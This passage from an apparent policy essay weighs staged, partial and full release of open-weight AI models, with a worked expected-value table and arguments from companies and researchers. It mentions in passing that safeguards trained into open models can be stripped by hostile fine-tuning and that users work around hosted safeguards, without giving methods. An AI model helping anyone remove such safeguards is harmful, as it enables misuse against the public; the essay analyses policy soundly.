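even though each developer is right nine times in ten. This is a strong argument for a shared standard, which could make the result depend less on the most optimistic company.

### Releasing in stages or in part

A developer can widen access to a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, rather than publish it immediately or host it indefinitely. Casper and colleagues say the early stages let a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can.

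The worked example can show what this is worth. Suppose the developer hosts the model for six months first. The delay reduces the benefits of open release from 100 to 95. If there is a hidden danger, the developer has an 80% chance of discovering it during those months, in which case it keeps the model hosted and ends up with 70 − 50 = 20. Otherwise it publishes the dangerous model and ends up with 95 − 1,000 = −905. The expected value is

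95 × (1 − p) + p × (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 905) = 95 − 260p

| Plan | Expected value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 100 − 1,000p | Below 0.7% |
| Host first, then publish if no danger appears | 95 − 260p | Between 0.7% and 11.9% |
| Host permanently | 70 − 50p | Above 11.9% |

Staging is the best plan over a wide range of p, but only because the hosted period is likely to reveal the danger. If the chance of discovery were 20% instead of 80%, staging would be best only when p was between 2.7% and 3.3%. The chance could well be low, because users of a hosted model have to work around its safeguards, and a patient criminal can wait for the weights. A hosted period may reveal uses that no tester imagined, but it is a poor substitute for testing what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

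antirez argues that something like staging already happens across the industry, since open models arrive after similarly capable hosted ones have been available for some time. This does give developers useful warning. However, a hosted model with good classifiers may cause no trouble in an area where an unguarded one would. The comparison also fails if an open model is the first to acquire a particular ability.

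A developer can also release only part of what it has. It may publish a small model and host the large one, or publish the weights of a model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject. In 2019, OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, with the largest last. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might be shared only with verified users for approved purposes. Preventing a leak like that of Meta's first LLaMA model would require much better security, and each new recipient adds another place from which the weights could leak.

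### The case for publishing

The technology companies that opposed restrictions in July 2026 made their case in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and that this creates competition among chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the chip industry. They add that developers of open models learn less from users because they don't see users' requests.

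The benefit to research is easier to demonstrate. Scientists need the weights to study a model's inner workings, and if a company retires a hosted model, nobody can repeat an experiment on it. Much of the evidence on how poorly safeguards trained into a model resist modification comes from researchers who could download models and attack them. Some research also requires the training data, which developers usually keep private, such as tracing a model's biases to their source.

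Privacy matters most to users like the hospital. OpenAI expects open models to be especially useful in global health, where cost and privacy are often obstacles. It reports that gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as high as o3 on a test of realistic medical conversations.

Governments have a similar interest in independence. After Washington's order on Fable, a foreign health service has some reason to worry about relying on an American host. Open weights also let a country or company decide what a model should refuse, instead of accepting one developer's rules.

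Some supporters go further and argue that American open models would make the world safer. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that American developers are better placed than Chinese ones to build strong safeguards and spread them. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This could give companies a strong reason to run tests like OpenAI's. But his larger argument relies on safeguards that are hard to remove, and nobody has yet shown that they can build those for a leading model.

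### The case for holding back

People who favour restriction mostly accept these benefits but argue that they can't compensate for a catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because models' abilities are growing quickly and people may notice a dangerous threshold only after a published model has crossed it.

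Past releases provide little evidence about more capable models. But requiring proof of safety could stop almost every release, since no test can reduce p to zero. In the worked example, publishing is the better choice when p is small enough. Withholding a model can also do harm, for example when a hospital can't analyse an attack because a hosted model misclassifies its staff as hackers. The case for restriction is strongest where the possible loss is enormous, few honest users need the ability and no other model supplies it. Help with making a pandemic virus fits that description much better than help with finding software flaws.

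Relying on developers' restraint may also get harder. Wallace and colleagues expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach "High" capability. Many more organisations can train a small model than a leading one, so a policy of restraint would need many more of them to cooperate.

### Against a ban, but divided over testing

Few large companies want to prohibit open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that even some of the letter's signatories offer mostly closed models. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as writing that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

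Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but it also opposes a ban. In a statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disputed the letter's claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. He proposes compulsory tests to settle such questions before release.

The letter's signatories also support rigorous evaluation. They differ from Amodei mainly in asking for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and opposing premature restrictions. Requiring demonstrated harm is sensible when mistakes can be corrected, since it avoids blocking useful products because of imaginary dangers. It works badly for published weights, because by the time the harm is demonstrated, the developer can no longer prevent it from happening again.

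The signatories' comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. Web server owners install security fixes to protect themselves, but a criminal using an open model has no reason to switch to a safer version.

There is more agreement about what a safer open model might look like. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable parts, and antirez accepts that developers could leave certain branches of science out of the training data and still have a useful model. Either approach could reduce the danger before the developer has to decide whether to release the model, though more so for biology than for hacking.
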